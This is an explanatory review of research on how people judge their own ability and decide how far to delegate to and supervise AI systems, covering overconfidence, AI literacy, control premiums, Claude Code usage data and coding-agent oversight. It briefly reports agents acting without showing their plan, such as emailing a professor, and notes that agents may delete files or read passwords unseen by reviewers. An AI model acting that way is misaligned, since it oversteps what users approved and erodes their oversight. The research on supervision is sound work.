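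Koch notes that researchers still disagree about how to measure and interpret the Dunning-Kruger effect. They dispute whether the pattern is partly statistical. Suppose nobody knows how good they are, and everyone guesses that they are better than 65% of people. The bottom quarter are on average better than 12.5% of people, so they overestimate themselves by 52.5 points. The top quarter are on average better than 87.5%, so they underestimate themselves by 22.5 points. This looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, even though low and high scorers know equally little about their own ability.

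Luck can exaggerate the link between low ability and overconfidence through regression to the mean. Caplin and colleagues measured ability and calibration on the same 80 faces, so an unlucky participant would look both less able and more overconfident than they were. With 80 faces, luck alone gives each person's score a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

Caplin and colleagues also estimated how calibration affects inequality, measured as the gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted performance. AI reduced this gap by 34%, and they calculate that it would have reduced it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The calculation depends on less able people being worse calibrated, so if chance made that link look stronger than it is, the benefit of perfect calibration would be smaller.

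Even if these objections are correct, low performers may still judge themselves poorly. Researchers could test this by sorting people by skill with one set of questions, then using another set to measure how closely people's estimates of their scores track their actual scores. If Kruger and Dunning are right, low performers' estimates should track their scores less closely than high performers' estimates do. If luck explains much of the pattern, many low scorers are more skilled than their scores suggest, so they lose less by refusing to delegate.

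### Overrating oneself and overrating the machine

People who are overconfident in themselves tend to delegate too little, and people who are overconfident in the machine tend to delegate too much. The table shows how many correct answers per 100 cases each error would lose, compared with the better choice, for a hypothetical novice who is right 60% of the time and a hypothetical expert who is right 85% of the time.

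| Mistaken belief | Tool's real accuracy | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates self (novice believes 80%, expert 95%) | 75% | Keeps the work, loses 15 | Keeps the work, loses nothing |
| Overrates self (novice believes 80%, expert 95%) | 90% | Delegates, loses nothing | Keeps the work, loses 5 |
| Overrates tool (both believe 90%) | 75% | Delegates, loses nothing | Delegates, loses 10 |
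| Overrates tool (both believe 90%) | 50% | Delegates, loses 10 | Delegates, loses 35 |

When a tool is mediocre, novices who overrate their own ability get worse results because they keep work the tool would do better. Experts are right to keep the work, and their overconfidence does harm only once the tool is better than they are. Overrating the tool harms experts' results more than novices', because experts give up better work. But these comparisons assume that nobody checks the output, and novices who overrate a tool may also stop looking for its mistakes.

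Beginners are not always overconfident. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment typically rated their own skill far below the AI's accuracy. Medical trainees know they are beginners, but the people guessing strangers' ages in Caplin and colleagues' experiment may have had no reason to think they were bad at it, which may be why overconfidence was so common there.

Expertise does not necessarily make people better judges of their own ability, as the physicians who estimated patients' heart function showed. Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved people's awareness of what they knew, and other work suggesting that trained experts can be less aware of this than beginners. Experts may therefore be right to handle most cases themselves but still keep some that the machine would handle better.

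Working with AI can also distort people's estimates of their own ability. Koch describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after they stopped using it. In two other experiments, with 246 and 452 participants, people solved logic problems like those on the US law school admission test. Those who used a language model did better than the usual standard, by about 3 points in the first experiment, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Low performers usually overestimate themselves more than high performers do, but this difference was no longer clear. A score earned with AI partly reflects the AI's ability, so it is a poor guide to how well someone would do alone.

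Self-confidence may still help people supervise work they have delegated. Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported putting more effort into evaluating and steering its output. These are self-reports, so they do not show whether the confident workers caught more errors.

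## Does knowing the tool have the same effect as knowing the task?

People who know a task well can compare a system's answer with their own. Someone who knows about AI in general, or has used one tool for a long time, may know how often it fails but not whether a particular answer is right. The two kinds of knowledge also seem to affect reliance differently. In most of the experiments on wrong advice, people with more task expertise followed it less often. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people follow its advice more. Frequent users are also much more likely than others to say they understand AI, although they score barely higher on tests.

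### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of its advice, people who know a little would follow it too readily because they overrate their understanding, and people who know a lot would follow it about as often as they should. They preregistered their study and surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden.

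Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which some or all of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

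Each participant also received a score from 0 to 1 for "AI background", the index of knowledge, experience and familiarity mentioned earlier. Experience made up two fifths of the score, and familiarity, such as having heard about AI from friends or the news, made up another two fifths. The knowledge quiz made up the remaining fifth. It counted for less because it was hard, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks. The score therefore reflects exposure to AI more than tested knowledge.

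The table shows how often people changed their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation, according to Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The bottom row overstates the final fall because it uses a perfect score of 1, which nobody in the sample achieved. The model's published coefficients give 16% for that score, but about 19% for the highest score in the sample, 0.86. About three quarters of participants scored below 0.32, so the estimates for high scores depend on relatively few people. The evidence that some exposure to AI makes people follow it more is stronger than the evidence about very knowledgeable people.

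The table also counts changes after right and wrong advice together, so a changed answer is not necessarily a sign of over-reliance. The different versions of the recommendation seem to have been equally common, which would make the advice right about half the time, no better than chance when there are only two possible answers. Participants would have gained nothing on average by following it more, unless they could tell which recommendations were right.

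An analysis in the appendix suggests that some could. It covers changes that corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Among people who got at most two practice rounds right, corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% of these changes as AI background increased. It isn't obvious why knowing about AI would help anyone recognize an aircraft, and people with more AI background may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they looked.

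Success in the practice rounds had a simpler effect. People who got none of the five right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of those who got all five right. The practice scores were mostly luck, so they are a poor measure of task expertise. Pure guessing would produce an average of 2.5 right answers with a standard deviation of 1.12, and the actual figures were 2.65 and 1.21. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score to measure self-confidence, which fits it better. People who had received encouraging feedback were less willing to give up their own answer, whether or not they were any better at the task.

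### Why people who know less may want AI more

Horowitz and Kahn's least informed participants were slightly wary of AI, but Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, report that the least informed people are usually the most eager to use it. In four polls, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted instead that people who know more about AI want to use it more, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

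Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions. In one study, 234 undergraduates took the longer test, read a sample of ChatGPT's writing and rated how they would use such a program for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice. The scale ran from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). On average, their ratings were 0.05 points lower for each additional question they got right, or about half a point lower for ten more.

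The table gives the correlations that the published statistics imply for this study and three others.

| Participants | What they reported | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for writing assignments | −.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person for five tasks | −.32 |
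| 1,000 online participants | Interest in AI products and services | −.07 |

The link is consistent but modest, and in the last study it is tiny. Careless answers could produce some of it, because someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and also report using tools fairly often, when most people may hardly use them. In the student study, 42% of participants failed an attention check, although the result remained significant without them. In the study of past use, the link was largely unchanged when the researchers controlled for scores on a general knowledge test. Careless answering would have lowered those scores too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole link.

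Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical. A person who doesn't know how a program could predict whether a joke is funny may imagine that it has a sense of humor, and feel awe. Someone who knows that the program matches patterns in data will be less impressed. Participants' ratings of how magical AI seemed fit this account. Participants who knew more about AI were less interested in using it, but fear and doubts about its ability do not explain this, because these participants feared AI less and considered it more capable.

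The effect of AI literacy also depends on the kind of task. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer AI or a human to do various tasks. For tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotions or humor, people with lower AI literacy were more favorable to AI than people with higher literacy. The reverse was true for tasks that seem to need only qualities that machines share, such as logic.

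This reversal may partly reconcile the two sets of results. Identifying an aircraft from its features seems closer to the second kind of task, so one might expect people who know something about AI to follow it more than people who know nothing. The studies also measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn's score was based mostly on exposure, while Tully and colleagues tested knowledge. Changing an answer in response to advice is also a different decision from choosing to use AI at all.

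Tully and colleagues' results suggest that the people most willing to delegate a poem or an essay may be among the least able to anticipate where the system will fail, though the researchers did not measure how well anyone checked AI's work. People with more task expertise are also sometimes less willing to accept a system's help, as the national security professionals were, but they can rely on their own answer instead. Someone who only knows how language models work may distrust a model's essay on the First World War without being able to find the mistake in it.

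### Claiming to understand AI

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports the two experiments mentioned earlier, in which people solved law school admission problems with GPT-4o and overestimated their scores. Participants had to send the model at least one message about each of the 20 problems. In the first experiment, they averaged 13.0 right answers, slightly fewer than the 13.7 the model got by itself, but thought they had got 16.5. Of the participants, 59% described using the model in ways that the researchers classed as showing high trust, such as copying in the questions without examining the replies.

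Participants then rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding did not score any higher, but they overestimated their scores by more, with a correlation of .21 in the first experiment and .20 in the second. Overestimation was more weakly correlated with the other two parts of the questionnaire, critical appraisal of AI and practical use of it, and only one of those four correlations (two per experiment) was statistically significant. In the second experiment, people who claimed more technical understanding were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as measured by their confidence in each answer.

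A correlation of .2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences in overestimation, and it may have little to do with knowledge of AI. Some people may rate themselves highly on everything, including both their technical understanding and their test scores. In the second experiment, the group without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, about as much as the 3.8 points in the group with AI. But the group without AI did not fill in the literacy questionnaire, so the experiment can't show whether the people who claimed the most understanding of AI would have been just as overconfident when working without AI.

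In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, co-author Robin Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. That may be true, but the experiments are weak evidence for it because they did not test what participants knew. In the studies Verí pooled, self-rated AI literacy was almost unrelated to test scores. A safer conclusion is that a supervisor's claim to understand AI is no reason to expect them to judge their work with it accurately.

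Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found a similar gap between claimed and tested knowledge in an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Respondents said whether they understood the basics of how AI works, then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate.

| Group | Say they understand the basics | Average share of statements judged correctly |
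|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 82% | 49% |
| All adults | 59% | 48% |

Daily users are 27% of all adults, so we can infer that about 50% of other adults claimed to understand the basics and that they also scored about 48% on average. Someone who guessed on every statement would get about half right, so both groups showed hardly any knowledge of the points tested. The statements may have been unusually hard, but daily users were more confident without giving noticeably better answers.

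Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, concludes that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. The survey is consistent with this, although people who already feel confident about AI may be more likely to use it every day. People who practice with a chatbot learn how to get answers from it, but they may learn little about its errors if they never find out which answers were wrong.

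### Practice with a coding agent

Programmers can often find out when a tool's work is wrong, because they can run the code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming, to show how people supervise it as they gain experience with it. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

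People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Growing complacency might explain the first trend, but it should make users interrupt less. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Practiced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The IT veterans described earlier, by contrast, often declined to let a tool carry out a repair. However, they had long experience of the work and only an hour of training on the tool, whereas the Claude Code records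 measure use of the tool and not programming skill. Anthropic examined programming skill in a separate study in June 2026.

The change in settings could increase interruptions even if nobody became more watchful. Suppose that users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If 20% of sessions are automatic, users will interrupt 5% of all turns, and if 40% are automatic, 9%. With these invented rates, the change in settings explains the whole increase. If the real difference between the two settings is smaller, something else must explain part of the increase. Comparing beginners and experienced users who have the same setting would show how much.

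Some of the rise in automatic approval may have come from people who wanted it from the start but took a while to find the setting or change it. Anthropic acknowledges that the product's default may explain part of the shift.

Experienced users may also give the agent harder work. Anthropic found that people interrupt more often on complex tasks, so a move to harder projects would increase interruptions even if users didn't change how they supervise.

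Dissatisfied users may also leave, which would affect both trends. The published approval figures combine everyone who reached a given number of sessions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always approve automatically and 800 never do. If all 200 of the first group but only 300 of the second are still using the tool at 750 sessions, automatic approval will have risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. The approval data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so the real users who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five sessions a day, which is certainly unusual. Following the same people over time would separate changes in behavior from changes in who remained.

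Even if experienced users monitor more actively, the figures are not evidence that they catch more errors. Anthropic had its AI model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models or better instructions could explain both changes, so a high rate of intervention is not in itself a sign of good supervision.

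Users who stop approving each step may also give up less oversight than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Most requests were probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading them. Still, the company thinks many users were approving out of habit, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

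On August 14, 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several subscription plans so that an automated check reviews the agent's actions and the user no longer has to approve each one. New users on those plans now start with settings close to those many experienced users ended up with. If these new users also interrupt more as they gain experience, a change of settings will be a less likely explanation, though the same pattern could still appear if tasks get harder or dissatisfied users leave.

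## Why do people keep control or micromanage when delegating would pay?

Experienced users of Claude Code tend to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Other people keep doing work that a system could do for them, or delegate it and then keep interfering. They may be right that delegating would take longer. They may also like being in control, or fear having to answer for the machine's mistakes. All three reasons can lead to the same behavior, so researchers need to know how much time and effort delegating would have taken before they can say that someone kept control without good reason.

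### When doing it yourself is faster

In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a 2026 essay, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania suggests a way to work out whether delegating pays. Suppose someone tries the AI once, checks the result, and does the job by hand if it isn't good enough. Let *T* be the time the job takes by hand, *s* the chance that the AI's work is good enough, and *k* the time it takes to give instructions and check. Delegating takes *k* + (1 − *s*)*T* on average, so

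time saved = *sT* − *k*

Mollick gives the example of a seven-hour task on which the AI succeeds 72% of the time and checking takes an hour. He says delegating it saves three hours on average, but 0.72 × 7 − 1 is about four. Three hours would be right if instructing and checking took two hours together.

Mollick's figures come from OpenAI's comparison of AI systems with experienced professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that a task takes 404 minutes by hand on average and that reviewing the AI's work takes 109 minutes, nearly twice the hour Mollick assumes. With those times and a 72% success rate, delegating saves an average of 182 minutes per task, so Mollick's answer is about right even though his assumptions don't produce it.

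An expert who could do the same job in two hours would lose time by delegating it, as the table shows.

| Time by hand | Instructing and checking | Minutes saved if the AI succeeds 72% of the time | Minutes saved if it succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 182 | 255 |
| 120 minutes | 109 minutes | −23 | −1 |
| 120 minutes | 120 minutes | −34 | −12 |
| 120 minutes | 32 minutes | 54 | 76 |

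The last row assumes that the expert has the same speed advantage in checking as in doing the work, which makes delegating worthwhile again. So fast experts are right to decline only if they aren't similarly fast at checking. Mollick argues that knowing the subject helps people give better instructions and spot errors sooner, which would raise *s* and lower *k*. But experts may also have higher standards, which would lower *s*.

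A better AI system doesn't help much if checking takes nearly as long as the job. Even a system that never failed would save the expert in the second row only 11 minutes, unless the expert trusted it enough to check less.

The 72% score belongs to one model, GPT-5.2, and includes ties with the human professional. Patwardhan and colleagues counted only wins when they calculated time savings. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, trying the AI once and then fixing its failures was 0.87 times as fast as working unaided. With GPT-5, which won 39.0%, it was 1.12 times as fast. Professionals who refused to delegate such tasks to GPT-4o therefore saved time, but they would lose time if they kept refusing with a much better model.

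The formula assumes that people redo every failed job and catch every mistake. But when experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they most often called it acceptable but weaker, so redoing it by hand may be unnecessary. The experts also rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and one of those could do harm that far outweighs the hours saved.

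People can also take work back too soon. If each review takes 109 minutes and the AI succeeds 72% of the time, repeating the request until it succeeds would take about 151 minutes of review on average (109/0.72), compared with 404 minutes to do the task by hand. Someone who takes the task back after one bad draft therefore loses about four hours on average, if the next attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Often it won't be, because the AI may well fail again at a task it has already failed once.

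Small differences in ability can justify very different behavior. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the chance of success against the effort of doing the job and checking the AI. In its illustrative example, success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure, and the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. For a worker who can't spot the AI's errors, delegating lowers the expected value of the outcome by 1.4 points (10% of 14) but saves the effort of working by hand. The worker should delegate everything if avoiding that effort is worth 1.5 points, but nothing if it is worth 1.3.

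In this model, people have more reason to keep the work if they can do it quickly, and more reason to delegate and check it if they are good at spotting errors. Experts are often both fast and good at spotting errors, so the model leaves open whether they should delegate more than novices. Under the model, one colleague could delegate everything and another nothing even if neither especially likes control.

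### What people will pay to stay in control

To measure a wish for control, researchers have to rule out the possibility that people simply expect to do better themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) did this in *The Control Premium* by comparing the bets people made with the odds those people had estimated.

In their working paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describe an experiment with 108 people, mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the main versions, participants looked briefly at ten puzzles they would have to solve and ten that a partner would have to solve. They estimated the chance that each puzzle's solver would get it right. Then they repeatedly chose whether to win $20 if they solved one of their own puzzles or if their partner solved one of the partner's.

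Someone interested only in money would always bet on whoever seemed more likely to succeed. According to the published paper, participants following that rule would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The researchers paired the puzzles at random, so accurate estimates would have favored each side about equally often. Overconfidence therefore explains about 6.4 points of the excess over 50%, and the wish for control explains the other 8.5. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected winnings to rely on themselves, a sacrifice called the control premium.

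By the stricter of two measures in the working paper, 45 of the 69 people who followed a consistent rule took the better odds, 18 accepted worse odds to keep control, and 6 accepted worse odds to avoid it. Seeing the odds may weaken the wish for control. Participants bet on themselves 59.9% of the time when the screen showed their own estimates of the odds, and 64.9% when they saw the puzzles and gave no estimates, though that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

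*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) also found that most people value making a decision for its own sake. In the experiment, described in the working paper (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013), one player (the principal) could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to another player (the agent). More effort made the project more likely to succeed but cost money. The principal named the lowest level of effort from the agent at which they would delegate.

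At that level, the principal regarded keeping the decision and delegating it as equally good. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. When principals later valued the two gambles without any mention of the game, they valued the one that came from delegating 16.7% more on average. In effect, someone whose own decision was worth $100 would delegate only once the agent's decision was worth about $117.

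The premium people placed on keeping control rose with the amount at stake, so they may be most reluctant to delegate the most important decisions. It also rose when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, which suggests that fear of a selfish agent was not the main reason for keeping control.

These experiments don't show whether experts value control more than novices do. Effort in the project game was a number that players chose, so nobody could be skilled at it. The puzzles did require skill, but the main results don't compare good solvers with bad ones. Participants also could delegate only to another person, not to a machine. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) found that people in a large online sample varied greatly in how much they valued choosing for themselves, and looked for links with personality and socioeconomic background.

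People seem to like having control over AI partners. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), participants who worked with AI partners in a computer game strongly preferred a partner whose behavior they could adjust over one with hidden settings, even after the researchers accounted for game scores. They also found the adjustable partner more predictable, so they may have liked it partly because it was easier to plan around.

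### The right to make small changes

A small say in the result can be enough to make people accept an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy and knew that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

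One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. Two other groups could choose the model and then either adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles or replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. People who could make changes were considerably more likely to choose the model, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In a second experiment, the amount of change allowed made little difference to how many people chose the model.

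Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control but did not particularly want more. Alternatively, people may have hoped to fix the model's worst mistakes and thought even a small correction would help. In a further experiment, participants were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could adjust them, so the preference isn't specific to machines.

Letting people make small changes to a model's forecasts can reduce error, even if most of the changes are bad, if it keeps people from rejecting the model. Someone who moves a forecast by at most 10 percentiles can add no more than 10 percentiles to its error, while someone who rejects the model could add more. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made algorithmic forecasts worse. Their own participants were 22 years old on average, and a veteran forecaster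 might not be satisfied with so little control.

Having a say can also reduce what people earn. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game they could use an AI adviser that suggested offers, in another a coach that commented on their own offers, and in the third a delegate that bargained for them. All three used the same language model, which played better than people did.

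The AI adviser was the favorite of 44% of participants, while only 19% preferred the AI delegate. Yet groups' total gains rose significantly only when participants had access to the delegate. Participants with the adviser or coach changed or ignored the AI's proposals, even though these would have created more value than their own.

This is good evidence that intervening can be costly, including to others in the group. Players who did not use the delegate gained 21.6% more when others in their group used it, but there was only suggestive evidence that people gained by using it themselves. Someone who preferred the adviser may therefore have given up little of their own money.

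### Answering for the result

Fear of blame can make delegating worse for a worker than doing the job by hand, even when delegating would benefit the employer. Suppose the penalty for failure in Huang and colleagues' example rises by 10 points, so that success is now worth 24 points more than failure. The worker's expected loss from delegating without checking then rises from 1.4 points to 2.4. Someone who can do the job by hand for 2 points of effort should have delegated before but should now keep the work, even though neither their ability nor the AI's has changed.

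The senior IT staff who worried about bringing down a key server may have made a similar calculation. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found a related pattern among 20 computer science students who used an AI agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. After each task, students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. They most wanted it to ask when it emailed a professor (4.65), and their trust also fell most sharply after that task, to 3.10. Checking whether an assignment was ready to submit had higher stakes, but students did not react the same way, perhaps because they could verify the agent's answer.

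Some students were unhappy that the agent had acted without showing them its plan, even when they rated the result as a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". Asking to see an email before it goes out is sensible, even if it may sound like a wish for control for its own sake, because reading the email takes a minute and nobody can take it back once it is sent.

The email couldn't be unsent, another person would see it, and it would reflect on the student, so the experiment can't show how much of the reaction came from accountability. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same task and system and vary only who is held responsible for a failure. Mosier and colleagues varied accountability among pilots, but they studied how pilots checked automation already in use, not whether pilots would delegate to it.

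### Founders and everyday users

Believing that AI can do a job doesn't always make people willing to delegate it. *Delegating to AI*, a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning, surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups. The founders estimated how often AI could answer customers' questions as well as a skilled person. They also rated how likely they would be to delegate the work, and the average ratings were 39.3% for AI alone, 42.2% for a person alone, and 74.2% for a person working with AI.

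The researchers then showed founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance in customer service. Compared with the pessimistic version, the optimistic one raised founders' estimates of AI's ability by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4. So beliefs about ability matter, but they explained only a minority of the variation in willingness to delegate, which differed widely even among founders with similar beliefs.

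The rest can't be treated as a control premium, because other factors could explain it. A founder may worry about damage to the brand, or want to hear customers' complaints first-hand. People also use percentage scales differently, so their answers would vary even if they all felt the same. The decision was also hypothetical, and founders might behave differently if they had to pay for the staff.

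Task-specific reasons also matter outside work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine everyday tasks, each from a different area of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI agent to do if it could do the whole task. They chose "the entire amount" 15.0% of the time and "none" 16.0% of the time. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8% of answers were "none", compared with 10.4% for travel.

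Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting to delegate. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the same task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that delegating would make life less fulfilling. Someone who enjoys cooking may therefore keep doing it even if they trust the AI's recipes and don't care about control. Self-rated knowledge of AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. They did not test people's skill at the tasks.

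Wheeler and colleagues emphasize that people often want the AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Some participants asked for this, including one who wanted to approve every appointment before the agent confirmed it. But when people described in their own words how the AI should help, only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly included a right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted, so we can't tell from the survey how many people would insist on it.

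### When supervision becomes micromanagement

People tend to call supervision micromanagement when they dislike it. Researchers can test for micromanagement if they define it as intervention whose losses exceed the value of the errors it catches. The losses include the supervisor's time and any correct outputs that the supervisor spoils.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 reports and gets 90 right. A supervisor spends 10 minutes checking each one, fixes six of the wrong ones and spoils two of the right ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. If each wrong report would take three hours to correct later, the supervisor has spent nearly 17 hours to save 12, which is micromanagement. If each would take 10 hours, the checking saves 40 hours and is worthwhile. The supervisor steps in equally often in both cases, so the frequency of intervention alone doesn't show whether someone is micromanaging.

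The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Texas measured part of this loss in a study of 523 employees. According to KPMG's *AI is redefining career success. Empower your talent to thrive*, the employees had been at the firm for less than 18 months. They worked with an AI agent on realistic assignments, such as analyzing financial information and making recommendations. The AI also did each assignment alone as a baseline. The table gives the results from McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*.

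| Result compared with the AI alone | Share of employees | Foundational skills | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 50.1% | High | Directed the AI and refined its work over several rounds |
| About the same | 25.8% | Lowest | Accepted its work with little scrutiny |
| Worse | 24.1% | As high as those who did better | Criticized its work but rarely improved it |

About 126 employees spent time on the AI's work and ended up with something worse than the AI had produced alone. They often pursued irrelevant issues or steered the AI in the wrong direction. Yet they had scored higher than the people who mostly left the AI's work as it was on all three foundational skills: critical thinking, AI literacy and domain knowledge, which is close to task expertise. Knowing more evidently did not stop them from intervening badly, and it may have given them more to object to.

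But the researchers grouped people by their results, so luck could have affected who ended up in which group. If the AI's work varies from one attempt to the next, someone who accepted a poor attempt unchanged could score below the baseline without having interfered. The published summaries don't include the threshold for counting a result as better or worse. KPMG also sells advice on managing staff who work with AI, so it has an interest in finding that they need training. The study included nobody who had been at the firm for more than 18 months, so it can't show whether senior staff interfere more.

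There is very little direct evidence that task expertise causes micromanagement. Hoffman and colleagues did not measure their hiring managers' skill, and some of the senior IT staff's refusals may have been sensible.

Researchers could test this directly by giving veterans and beginners the same AI output and randomly preventing half of each group from changing it. Comparing the value of the final work, minus the value of the time spent on it, would show whether veterans' changes improved the work enough to justify the time. The researchers could also measure each person's control premium with bets like those of Owens and colleagues. If the veterans who interfered most wastefully also paid the most to bet on themselves, a wish for control would be a likely reason. If not, those veterans may just have overestimated how many errors they could catch.

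## How do experts and novices supervise AI agents that carry out whole tasks?

A supervisor can accept or reject a single answer when a system labels a scan or suggests a forecast. An AI agent may make dozens of choices before it returns a working program or a finished analysis, so its supervisor has to decide what to ask for, how much to hand over at once, when to step in and how closely to check the result. Agents seem to achieve more for people who know the task well, but even experts miss serious errors in work that looks finished.

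### What supervising an agent involves

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers with at least three years of experience supervise coding agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they did it. The researchers started from Sheridan's model of how people supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor plans the work and then translates the plan into commands. An agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language, so these developers did both at once by writing down the goal, the limits and how they would judge the result.

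While the agent worked, some developers followed its progress and others left it alone. One used the time to plan the next job, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Afterwards, the developers read the changes, ran tests or tried out the program. If something was wrong, they either explained it to the agent or fixed it themselves when that was faster. One developer said you could see only at this stage where the agent had filled gaps in the plan by guessing.

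Even professional programmers can find it hard to review agents' code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

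In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found signs of the same problem in work records from 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, coding became more productive, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. As a result, some of the gain in coding did not reach the firms' software output.

Reading the code carefully also doesn't cover everything an agent does. An agent may delete files or read passwords, and the code may not show it. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could be due to chance.

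Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much freedom they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities for only 2%. This suggests that the way people supervise agents depends more on the person than on the kind of work, although some of the variation between developers may come from differences in how they use rating scales. Records of real sessions give a better idea of how much of the variation between people comes from expertise.

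### Experts and novices in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than a researcher, read the transcripts, listed the important decisions in each session, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write.

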